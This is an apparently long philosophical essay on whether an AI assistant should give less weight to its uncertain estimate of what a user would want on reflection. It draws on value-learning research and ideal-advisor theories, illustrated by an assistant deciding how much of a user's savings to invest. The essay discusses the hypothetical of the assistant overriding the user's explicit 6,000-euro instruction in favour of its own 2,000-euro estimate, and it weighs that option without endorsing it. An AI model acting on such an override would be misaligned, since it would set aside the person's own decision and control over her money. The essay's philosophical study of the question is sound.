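# Should AI give less weight to what people would want on reflection because it is uncertain?

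## The argument for discounting, and the terms it uses

Value learning is the design of AI systems that infer what people value and act on the inference. Such a system can go by what a person says she wants, by what her choices suggest, or by an estimate of what she would want if she were better informed and had thought the matter through. Several philosophers and AI researchers have favoured the estimate, because people say and do things they later regret. But nobody can observe the better-informed version of a person. Some conclude that an AI system should therefore give the estimate less weight than her words and choices, while others dispute that this follows.

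Suppose Ana has 10,000 euros in savings and a friend who is opening a restaurant. She tells her AI assistant, which can move money on her behalf, to put 6,000 euros into the restaurant. The assistant also has records of how she has saved, spent and lent, and those choices suggest a figure of 4,000. It estimates that Ana would choose 2,000 if she were informed about the restaurant trade and deciding calmly.

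The 6,000 euros are Ana's stated preference, which is what a person says she wants, including in instructions to an AI system. The 4,000 are her revealed preference, which is what an observer infers she wants from her choices. Together, these are her actual preferences. The 2,000 are an estimate of her idealized preference, which is what a person would want for her actual self under specified better conditions, such as full information and calm reflection. The words "for her actual self" matter because an Ana who understood restaurants might put in more of her own money, since she could spot trouble early and get out, yet advise the real Ana to put in less.

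The idealization procedure is the specified change that turns actual preferences into idealized ones. In Ana's case, the change is learning some facts about restaurants and thinking at a calmer time. *Preferences*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, sets a higher standard by defining idealized preferences as those a person would hold with perfect information and judgment. Deciding how much the procedure should change is a large part of the difficulty, and the estimate for Ana assumes only a modest improvement.

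A discount reduces the weight given to an estimated idealized preference because the estimate is uncertain. If the assistant gave its estimate full weight, it would transfer 2,000 euros although Ana had asked for 6,000. That would be an override, which means acting on an estimated idealized preference against what the person says or chooses. With a discount, the assistant would transfer a sum closer to 4,000 or 6,000 euros.

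A laboratory experiment found a gap much like the one between Ana's words and her record. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries (gambles with known prizes and chances) and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a subject's past choices, and a second received the subject's instructions. Ellis and Huang then compared both agents' picks in 13 new pairs with the subject's own. Across the 267 subjects in the analysis, the agent given past choices matched 74% of the subjects' new decisions, and the agent given instructions matched 71%. An agent given only two past choices did as well as the one given instructions.

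A difference of three points is small, and the instructions worked better for about a quarter of the subjects. When subjects had to pick the agent that suited them, they chose the better one about as often as they would have by chance. The experiment has no counterpart to Ana's third figure. Ellis and Huang treated a person's later choices as the correct answer, which suits their question but doesn't account for subjects who would revise those choices after thinking them over.

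### Why designers looked past what people say and do

The case for having AI systems learn values starts from the difficulty of writing those values down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines telling a machine far more capable than any human to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, and its makers can patch only the gaps they think of. Soares compares the task to recognising cats in video. Programmers cannot write a rule for what a cat looks like, so they train a system on labelled examples, and a system might learn what to value in a similarly indirect way.

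The most direct evidence available to such a system is people's actual preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a prominent way of training chatbots, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as learning from stated preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from revealed preferences and infers the goal that best explains a person's observed behaviour. With either method, the system may inherit the person's mistakes.

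Some of these mistakes come from ignorance. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. People make other mistakes even when they are fully informed. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points to addiction and to people who give far too much weight to near rewards over distant ones. He adds that people with few opportunities may learn to want less than they could have. In his view, an AI system that served "informed preferences", meaning what a person would want if she were rational and informed, could avoid many of the errors that come from limited information and poor reasoning.

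A model can predict someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values, and weakness of will shows this most clearly. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They therefore built a model of choice that allows for false beliefs and temptation, and used it to infer the preferences that might explain a person's choices.

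In one example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated diner eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that treats every lapse as random noise infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model also used her route, which once led towards the café and past the doughnut shop, where she gave in. It put the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59, which is not much better than even, whereas a simple count of her meals would favour the doughnut shop.

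Learning what people care about also appealed to those who had very capable systems in mind. A system that imitates human behaviour can at best do as well as humans, as *What is ambitious value learning?* points out, but one that has learned what people care about could achieve more of it than they would themselves. Soares considers an instruction such as "do what I would want, if I had more knowledge and time to think" for goals that the operators cannot yet state. He connects this instruction with what philosophers call ideal advisor theory, and doubts that any of the designs he has surveyed could capture it.

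*Position* (2026) still urges developers to align AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws. It observes that people say they want factually correct answers, but in the moment they give higher ratings to answers that feel right to them. Gabriel had already identified the drawback of correcting for this kind of gap. Designers who aim at informed preferences must apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences they observe, which takes them beyond the evidence of what anyone has said or done.

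### The argument

The argument for discounting turns that price into a reason for caution. It has three premises.

1. An AI system should serve what a person would want after idealization.
2. The system's estimate of what she would want after idealization is more uncertain than its knowledge of what she says and does.
3. A more uncertain source should get less weight.

Therefore an AI system should discount idealized preferences in favour of actual ones. In Ana's case, the assistant should aim in principle at whatever she would choose when informed and calm. But its estimate of that choice, 2,000, is the least certain of the three figures, so it should transfer something closer to 4,000 or 6,000. The argument assumes that the idealized preference is the right target. Someone who thinks an assistant should simply do as its user asks has no use for a discount, because they already give the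 2,000 no weight.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning supports premise 2. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* illustrates the narrow kind with a system that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious system learns her preferences about long-term outcomes, and to serve them it might pursue subgoals quite different from hers for months or years. To do that, it must understand her preferences on subjects where people are typically very uncertain and answer even simple questions inconsistently, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. Ana faces such a question in weighing her savings against her friend.

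Yudkowsky had an early version of the discount in 2004. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He said three things, which he called spread, muddle and distance, should weaken the influence of such a wish. He described them as ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled.

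Spread is unpredictability. A calm and informed Ana might settle on 2,000, but she might about as easily settle on nothing or on 5,000. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would resent having invested and equally resent having stayed out. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. It is short if Ana would agree to 2,000 after a minute's explanation, and much longer if she would first need a long education in finance.

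Yudkowsky wanted all three to reduce the weight of a wish for something to happen more quickly than the weight of a wish to prevent something. If spread and muddle grew too large, the system was to stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way. He thought human friends should stop guessing sooner. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He meant this rule for people, who extrapolate badly and like to meddle, and he warned that a superintelligent machine calls for different precautions.

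### Four things a discount might be

These rules do different jobs, and the word "discount" can stand for at least four of them.

Discounting can mean correcting a noisy estimate. The assistant expects its estimate of 2,000 to be off, so it moves the estimate towards a figure it is more sure of. The adjustment shrinks as the assistant's predictions improve.

A discount can also be a penalty for risk. Even if 2,000 were the best single guess, the assistant might prefer a sum that would harm Ana less if the guess were wrong. The size of the discount then depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much it would harm her.

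Others mean that an AI should need stronger evidence to act than to refrain. For example, the assistant would need stronger evidence to make an investment Ana had not asked for than to hold back a transfer and warn her.

Finally, people may use the word to mean respect for the person's own decision. On this view, because the savings are Ana's, the assistant would have a reason to follow her instruction even if it knew for certain that she would choose 2,000 when informed and calm.

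The difference is easy to miss when predictions are poor, because all four then support caution about the 2,000. Perfect prediction would remove the correction for noise but not the respect.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, combines several of these concerns. It asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals and wellbeing, and to her right to decide matters within her own life. It warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But it also appeals to an idealized preference, since it accepts reliance on Claude of a kind that the user would endorse on reflection. The warning about assumptions reads most naturally as a guard against error, and the right to decide as a form of respect. The document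 leaves Claude to judge how to balance them in a case like Ana's.

The discussion below starts with premise 1, which depends on what an idealized preference is, whether there is any fact about what Ana would want after idealization, and which of her preferences an assistant may remove or correct before it counts them. Whether there is such a fact also matters for premise 2, because without one, an estimate of what she would want cannot be more or less accurate.

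Premise 2 makes a comparison, so it needs evidence on both sides. One side is how far Ana's words and past choices can mislead. The other is how much people change their choices on reflection and how well anyone can predict the change. Assessing premise 3 requires statistics, which covers how to weight uncertain estimates, and decision theory, which covers how to choose while the true preference is unknown. Someone who accepts all three premises may still resist the conclusion, since the assistant could ask Ana, wait a week, or require more certainty before it acts. Respect for Ana's own decision comes last because it doesn't depend on any of the premises and could favour the 6,000 even if the argument from uncertainty failed.

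## What an idealized preference is

Philosophers studied idealized preferences, the target in premise 1, long before anyone thought of building a machine to aim at them. Most wanted to explain what makes something good for a person, and many concluded that it is good for her because she would want it if she were not ignorant or confused. Ignorance can hide benefits as well as harms. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any, though he would love it.

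Their theories set different conditions for which wants count. This matters in practice for Ana's assistant, because the conditions determine which sum a theory recommends and how hard that sum is to work out.

### What Ana would have to know

John Stuart Mill proposed an early test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). If all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures prefer one, and not from a feeling of moral obligation, then that pleasure is more worth having. Sobel restates the idea for a single person. If someone is fully acquainted with two options and prefers one for itself, moral considerations aside, then that option does more for their well-being.

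An assistant could interview Mill's judges by finding people who had put savings into a friend's business at one time and left them in the bank at another. Their answers would be evidence, though about people with different friends and incomes. Sobel's version requires an Ana who knows both outcomes at first hand. It also excludes whatever part of the 6,000 euros she offers because she feels she owes it to her friend. If that is most of the money, the test could yield very little.

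Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered a more demanding standard, on which a person's good is what she would now desire on the whole if she accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to her and could fully imagine them. The figure of 2,000 euros is a hedge, the kind of sum people choose when they don't know how a venture will turn out. If Ana foresaw the restaurant closing within a year, she would invest nothing, unless she meant the money as a gift. She would have little reason to stop at 2,000 if she foresaw it doubling her money. Sidgwick's standard therefore probably yields either nothing or most of her savings, and the assistant cannot tell which without predicting how the restaurant will do.

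Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), required less knowledge but more repetition. He called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, repeatedly bringing the relevant information to mind, vividly and at the appropriate times. That information is limited to what the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic can supply. Nobody may sway the person with praise, rewards or prestige. Each time Ana felt drawn to say yes, she would go over the closure rates of new restaurants, her friend's business plan and the months it took her to save 6,000 euros. She would lose any belief that friends' restaurants usually do well, and some of her enthusiasm with it. Her wish to help a friend might survive, and Brandt would then count it as rational. Because the evidence does not reveal how this particular restaurant will fare, a hedge such as 2,000 euros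 makes sense again.

### The advisor and the advice

An idealized preference is what a better-informed version of a person would want for their actual self, because better information also changes what a person needs. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of a fully informed person, who wants no more information for himself because there is none left to get, although the rest of us can still benefit from learning. Likewise, an Ana who already knew what was in her friend's accounts would not pay an accountant 300 euros to check them, but the actual Ana might do well to.

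Philosophers call this kind of mistake a conditional fallacy. A definition appeals to what would happen under some condition, but bringing about that condition changes the thing being defined. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's theory as an attempt to avoid it. Railton starts with an actual person, A, and forms an idealized version, A+, by giving her unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of her own body, mind, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. What counts is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition.

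Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick and, without realizing it, dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the idealized version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear fluids, but he would still want to want them if he were in Lonnie's place.

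In Railton's view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, and those same facts explain what Lonnie-Plus, the imaginary advisor, would say. An observer who knows those facts can tell what is good for Lonnie without imagining the advisor. Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but drinks clear fluids and soon perks up while Lonnie stays listless. How people fare after getting what they wanted is therefore some evidence of what they would want if they were better informed, and an assistant could collect such evidence.

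Ana-Plus is harder to replace. If full knowledge of her circumstances includes the restaurant's future, then her view of the returns is as hard to predict as that of Sidgwick's Ana. But Ana-Plus would also take into account the habits of the actual Ana, such as whether she would lie awake over a 6,000-euro stake or could refuse a second request for money. Ana-Plus might recommend seeing the accountant before recommending any sum.

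Michael Smith applied the same structure to reasons for action. He argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. In *Internal Reasons* (1995), Smith distinguished between treating the rational self as an example to copy and treating it as an adviser, and supported the second with a case from the philosopher Gary Watson. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player is so angry that he wants to smash his opponent's face with his racket. A fully rational player would not feel this urge and would walk over to shake hands. If the actual player walked over, he might well hit his opponent, so his rational self would advise him to leave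 the court.

A calm and rational Ana might go to dinner with her friend and decline in person. But if the actual Ana has never managed to refuse this friend anything, she could come home having promised 8,000, so her rational self would advise her to answer in writing. Smith's demand for coherence can also change what she fundamentally wants. She may notice that she would never put money into a stranger's restaurant with the same prospects, and decide that she would rather help her friend by working there at weekends. An assistant that only corrected her beliefs about the restaurant trade would not reach that answer.

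None of these procedures guarantees that the advisor has good will, though the word "advice" suggests it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, compares the advisor with John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We can learn about John's goals from that desire, but not about what is good for his neighbour. Similarly, if an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, that would show only that he held a grudge against his actual self. Stipulating that the advisor is benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent person promotes someone's well-being, which is what the theory is meant to define.

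This circularity is less of a problem for a designer than for a philosopher, because an assistant needs a workable target but not a definition of the good. But an assistant told to imagine a benevolent Ana-Plus needs some prior idea of what benefits Ana, so it would be relying on a judgement about her welfare that doesn't come from her preferences.

Shemmer suggests two limits on the advice. It must be reasonable, and someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust must be able, at least in principle, to see why she should accept it. Suppose an informed self undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. He may want his actual self to convert too, but he cannot justify this from the actual self's standpoint. If Ana's sister is an accountant, the assistant could check its figure of 2,000 by considering whether its reasons would convince her. Shemmer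 also argues that a theory with these limits no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being, so the limits may suit advice better than a definition.

### Whether one mind could know enough

Sobel later defended the reasons for idealizing, but in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) he argued that the fullest form of it cannot work. He held that an advisor must know what each possible life is like in order to rank them, and that for many lives she could learn this only by living them.

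Suppose the advisor lives the possible lives one after another and remembers each. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) illustrates the difficulty with the assassination of President Kennedy. The news should shock her in every life in which she hears it, but if she remembers her earlier lives, it can shock her only once. Sobel considered an alternative in which she forgets each life before beginning the next. Every experience is then fresh, but at the end she must recover all the memories at once and rank the lives, and Sobel doubted that anyone could judge well after such an upheaval. He also thought a person might have several advisors who disagree. A fully informed Susan aged 20 and a fully informed Susan aged 50 could rank the same lives differently, and the theory has no rule for deciding which of them to believe.

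Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains her objection about character by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach leaves a person's tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer one. Rosati also doubted that people would or should care what such an advisor wanted for them. If a person hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of her would want her to order chocolate pie gives her no reason to order it.

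Norlin replies that Rosati has shown that this advisor is hard to imagine, but not that the advisor is impossible. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati's doubt about the advisor's authority. Rosati worried that a theory built on a person's current motives leaves no room for their ideals about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu counts those ideals among the person's current motives, so their informed self would start from them too.

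Campbell tries to show that the advisor can still rank the lives. He compares her task to having a series of dreams that each seem real at the time and that she remembers clearly on waking. She then compares lives two at a time, as often as she likes. A life gets two points for winning a comparison and one for a rough tie. If she cannot separate X from Y or Y from Z but is sure that X beats Z, the scores are three, two and one, so she has an order despite the ties. But Campbell gets this order by changing the question from which life she would want to which life feels most satisfying, and he accepts that an informed person might not want the most satisfying life for herself. The method could establish that Ana would feel better with her money in the bank without settling whether she would rather have stood by her friend.

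Others deny that the advisor has to live the lives. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong discussion, gives the example of heroin. After living as an addict, the advisor would feel an overpowering desire for heroin, but few people would take that desire as a reason to be given heroin themselves. The advisor can instead use her present values to judge the addict's life from a description. This argument is persuasive for heroin because almost everyone already rejects the perspective that addiction would produce. It is less persuasive for parenthood or religious faith, where people who have had the experience often say that outsiders misjudge it.

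In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern gives the reply that seems most useful to anyone designing an assistant. On Gwern's reconstruction, Sobel's argument assumes that the judge of lives must never err. But people judge lives imperfectly every day, and an imperfect judge may leave some lives unranked and make do with incomplete knowledge of others. Without that assumption, Sobel's difficulties become sources of error in an estimate. They are still serious, because they suggest that an assistant's error will grow with the amount of unfamiliar experience the idealized person must have absorbed.

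J. David Velleman's worry would remain even if the advisor needed only facts. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), he argued that a person can represent the same facts to herself in different ways, and that her desires may depend on which way she uses. Ana could learn that three in five restaurants like her friend's close early, or that two in five survive, or she could spend an afternoon with an owner who is selling his ovens. Each would inform her, but she might settle on a different sum. In a passage that Campbell quotes, Velleman added that a human being could know everything only if her psychology changed a great deal, and that many different changes would make this possible. There may therefore be several answers to the question of what Ana would want if she knew everything.

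Railton anticipated part of this. People seem to know how a person's desires would shift with a limited change in belief. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can consist of many limited ones, so a forecaster might reach A+ step by step. This assumes that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton calls a "big 'if'." Without that assumption, small errors accumulate and different orders may give different results. He also noted that giving someone the information and abilities she lacks might disturb her psychology enough to change the interests one hoped to discover, much as asking people about their preferences can affect the preferences they express.

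In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb objected that a person would need lifetimes to learn enough, and that her informed counterpart would be so unlike her that it is hard to see why even the counterpart's wishes for her should bear on her good. Brandt limited the information to the science of the day, which is at least finite, but Loeb thought that such a limit would make a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. If Lonnie had fallen ill before physicians understood dehydration, Brandt's procedure could have left his desire for milk intact, even though the milk would still have harmed him. Gwern answers the objection about lifetimes of learning by saying that limits on human learning need not bind a sufficiently powerful reasoner. That helps with computing the verdict, but it doesn't address Loeb's doubt about whether the verdict would still be the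 person's own.

### Correcting fewer errors

Nearly all of these objections depend on a strict reading of "full" information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments don't affect theories on which "fully informed" means knowing all that the person herself is capable of knowing. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) develops that option by separating ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, from informed preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgement about the choice in front of her. He thinks the ideal version is untenable. The informed version allows gaps and some inconsistency, and the amount of information it requires can vary with the person and the decision.

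*On the limits of idealized values* gives an example of modest idealisation. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is really a robot without consciousness, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness. Learning one fact is enough to change his preference, so we don't have to imagine an Alfred who has lived a thousand lives. The corrected preference is also recognisably his. This fits the intuition that *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* finds behind desire-based theories, that what makes a person's life good must not be foreign to what she herself cares about.

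Even a modest idealization, which corrects only the errors that matter to the choice, requires somebody to decide which errors those are. Fumagalli reports the critics' complaint that nobody can specify the right conditions without making value judgements. Ana's ignorance of closure rates is plainly relevant to her investment, but it is less clear whether her readiness to say yes to friends is an error or part of who she is. The sum the assistant arrives at depends on the answer. Sobel's later reply to David Enoch offers some guidance. Enoch doubts that anyone who grounds a person's good in her desires has a reason to idealize them. Sobel answers that better information gives a person a more accurate grasp of what each option would be like, just as cleansing the palate between flavours helps a person taste ice cream accurately. By that standard, the procedure should include the closure rates,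 but changing Ana's feelings about friendship would need further justification.

The more an idealization changes a person, the harder its result is to predict. If the assistant corrects only Ana's belief about how many new restaurants close, it might predict with some confidence that she would choose an amount between 4,500 and 5,500 euros. If she also had a calm week to think, the best guess might fall to 2,000, with anything from nothing to 5,000 possible. Smith's coherence could lead her to give up lending to friends, or to discover that she would love to run a restaurant herself, so the range would cover most of her savings. Full foresight would push the answer towards one end or the other, but the assistant could not predict which. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* goes further still, idealizing the character of all humankind as well as its knowledge.

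In general, the larger an idealization is, the more it corrects and the harder it is to predict. Sobel mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want. But a small idealization can correct a great deal when one piece of ignorance is causing the harm, as when a single fact about dehydration reverses what Lonnie wants. A large idealization can also be easy to predict. A person about to drink bleach by mistake would choose water under almost any idealization, however large.

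The strength of Premise 2 therefore depends on how far the preference is idealized. An assistant that aims at what Ana would want after learning the closure rates may know its target nearly as well as it knows her record, so it would have little uncertainty to discount. One that aims at the wishes of a fully informed Ana-Plus has a great deal of uncertainty. Instead of applying a discount, a designer could reduce the uncertainty by idealizing less, but would then have to accept the errors this leaves uncorrected.

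## Whether there is a fact to be uncertain about

A discount for error makes sense only if the estimate can be wrong. If the assistant estimates Ana's idealized preference at 2,000 euros, that is 1,500 too low only if something makes 3,500 the correct figure. Philosophers disagree about whether idealization uncovers a fact about what is good for a person, creates one, or does neither.

### Why idealize at all

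David Enoch raised the problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005) with the example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to charge the watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, even with a flat battery.

Enoch applied this to theories on which something is good for a person because she would want it under better conditions. Giving Ana the closure rates and a calm week would be like servicing the watch if something other than her wants settled what is good for her, because her wants would then become a better guide to it. On these theories nothing else settles it, so a theorist who thinks that wants make things good seems to have no grounds for passing over the wants Ana has today.

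Enoch considered other grounds for idealizing and rejected them. Idealized wants may give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but many theories could be tailored to give the same verdicts, so plausible verdicts are not enough to justify idealizing. People also idealize in daily life, by picturing an option more fully when they are unsure of it. Enoch thought they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that some things are good for them regardless of what they want, and that a clearer view helps to detect which. He concluded that idealizers must either admit that their procedure tracks facts independent of it or leave it without a justification.

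Enoch granted that his argument is much less of a problem for revisionary theories. These theories accept that ordinary talk about value may assume independent facts, and they offer a replacement that drops the assumption but keeps most of what is useful in that talk. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, since many prominent idealizers, including Brandt and Railton, meant their theories to be revisionary. A designer can also take this approach, since a rule for an assistant need not capture what people have always meant by "good for Ana".

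The dispute affects what the assistant's estimate could be wrong about. If there are independent facts about Ana's good, her informed choice is only evidence of them, and an assistant that predicted the choice perfectly might still be wrong about her good. If her informed choice is what makes a sum good for her, an assistant that predicted it perfectly could not be wrong about which sum is good for her. If nothing motivates idealization, premise 1 fails and there is no reason to aim at the 2,000.

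Sobel replies to Enoch that idealization does aim at independent facts, but ordinary ones about what each option is like. He compares it to an ice cream tasting, where the tester need not know which flavour ought to win and could even run the test double-blind. The precautions only make the taster's impressions accurate, and his liking then determines which flavour wins. A want formed without an accurate impression is in a sense a want for something else. If Ana pictures a full dining room when the real prospect is eighteen months of losses, her 6,000 euros are meant for a restaurant unlike the real one.

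Enoch also argued that actual wants are the natural starting point, because idealizers insist that a person's good must engage her as she is. Sobel answers that people seldom feel estranged from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange to avoid asking for fear that the answer might give them alien desires. Deferring to every actual want would also mean deferring to wants the person herself disowns.

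The ice cream case is a favourable one, however, because the taster presumably wanted enjoyment all along, so the test may only be showing him the means to it. Sobel replies that Enoch cannot rely on this reading, since Enoch objects just as much to theories that use information only to correct the means. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it doesn't help the assistant. Ana could have an accurate picture of the restaurant, and of another three years of saving, and still be torn between loyalty and security. It is also unclear whether the calm week makes her picture more accurate. She may see the risk of loss more clearly when she is calm, but better appreciate what the money would mean to her friend when she is excited.

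In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen objects that the reply justifies at best one aspect of an idealized account of a person's good. He proposes a different rationale, drawn from David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on every immediate desire end up in trouble by their own standards, such as with poor health or a broken marriage. So they learn to gather information, think about what they will want later and make their desires more coherent. On this view, the best perspective for judging one's own interests is the one that most reliably avoids such trouble, and saying so doesn't require assuming an independent standard of value.

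On Kauppinen's account, the procedure should include a calm week if people who take one are less often unhappy with how their investments turned out. This rationale is attractive to a designer because an assistant could check whether that is true. But it depends on what people count as a bad outcome, and the week might change that too. Ana might start the week dreading that she'll let her friend down and end it dreading that she'll lose her savings.

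Sobel also accepts that his rationale weakens wherever an idealization cannot give an accurate view of the options, so his own earlier doubts about an advisor who samples every life apply to it. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he later suggested that comparing possible futures two at a time might be enough, without one mind having to hold them all. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's original reply and answered it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

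The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how different its roles can be. Ana's case involves two of them. One is to show her what the options are like, and Sobel's reply gives a good reason for that. The other is to turn conflicting wants into a single answer, which is much harder to justify by pointing to the facts.

### Which idealized self to believe

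Joe Carlsmith focuses on the second role in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He begins with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written the goal of maximizing paperclips into a slot in its design. They can find out what Clippy values by reading the slot, without any idealization, and if they make Clippy cleverer, they can check that the goal is still there. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, feelings and habits, and their behaviour does not specify a goal either. Idealization is supposed to turn this tangle into coherent values. Nobody can check that it has left a person's values unchanged, because on this view its result defines them.

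He then takes the demand for full information literally. A being that knew everything relevant might need a brain the size of a galaxy, so he imagines a "galaxy Joe" who grew out of present Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines that compute things he has no way to explain. The closest comparisons he can offer are happiness and abstract jazz, though the machines are probably not conscious. Present Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be an enormous mistake.

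Galaxy Joe may have found something precious, or he may have gone wrong on the way and now be no better a guide than Clippy. Present Joe would agree with him after undergoing the same change, but that doesn't show which is true, because a change for the worse could produce the same agreement.

It can also be hard to tell insight from what Carlsmith calls mind-hacking in ordinary human cases. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears of it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had opened her eyes. One possible test is whether a method of persuasion would work with any message, as a drug or a hypnotic pattern might. But people come to love their home towns in much this way, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. Some messages might also do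 harm because of their content, and the test would miss these.

In Ana's case, an afternoon with a bankrupt restaurant owner and an evening at her friend's trial dinner could each change her mind without giving her false information. If there were an independent fact about what is good for her, insight would be whatever brought her closer to it. Without such a fact, we need another basis for choosing a procedure, and Carlsmith examines three.

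A procedure might be right regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Carlsmith finds full information the most promising candidate, since someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn from the world. But facts do not rank ultimate values. If Ana cannot work out from the facts she already has whether loyalty matters more than security, it is hard to see how the remaining facts would help. The order in which she learns them may also affect her conclusion, as Railton recognised. Adding conditions such as calm or empathy narrows the range of outcomes, but each addition is a value judgement that needs its own defence. Carlsmith asks why people should decide when calm and not when emotions are strong. He also asks whether, before putting down a dog, someone should consult a vastly more intelligent version of it, and if not, why humans are different.

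The person could instead choose the procedure herself. Ana may say she wants to decide about money calmly. But people can be as divided about how to decide as about what to do, and Ana may also believe that a good friend doesn't deliberate for a week. The procedure she chooses could depend on her mood or on what she read last. This approach also gives her wishes about how to decide authority over all her other wishes, although they are only wishes too. Worse, it treats them as infallible, when in practice people often question a method that would have them give up something they love. Some people would also choose methods that kept them permanently ignorant.

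Carlsmith's remaining option is to idealize a person by whatever procedure she would choose if she were idealized. This is circular until someone specifies how to idealize her in the first place. Requiring only that she end up approving of the procedure rules out very little, because a brainwashed person may be grateful for the brainwashing. Adding checks doesn't settle the matter either, because there is no natural place to stop. If ten copies of her should review each step of her reasoning for a thousand years, one can always ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

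In the discussion of the essay, Paul Christiano suggested that a person take small steps rather than large leaps, relying on each slightly improved self to choose the next improvement. He regards the ideal self as a useful guide to what is good, though not as its definition, especially for people too busy with emergencies to work out their values directly. Ana would probably welcome learning the closure rates, and might then decide to sleep on the matter. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable version of the self to defer to.

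Christiano expected the guide to lose its value quickly once the first few steps had dealt with the most obvious problems. He also thought that even simple steps involve value judgements, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Small steps keep the process close to Ana as she is now, but they don't guarantee a single outcome. She might equally approve of seeing an accountant first or her friend first, and each meeting could lead her to approve of a different next step.

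Carlsmith says the different procedures might converge. Even if they don't, a person's plausible idealized selves may agree on a lot. He expects that none of his would devote itself to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did, whatever else they disagreed about. When a reader asked about convergence, he called it an empirical question and guessed that people's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started.

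Carlsmith concludes that when the selves diverge, a person must partly decide which of them to treat as an authority. He describes a friend who was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, even if every procedure leads to it. Imagined selves can advise a person, but he decides whether to defer to them. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out this position. It is most convincing for conflicts between ultimate values. There is much less to decide when someone has made a simple error, such as Lonnie's about the milk.

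### Three kinds of uncertainty

The assistant's doubt about the 2,000 euros could therefore be of three kinds. They call for different responses, and giving less weight to what someone would want on reflection is a straightforward correction for error in only one of them.

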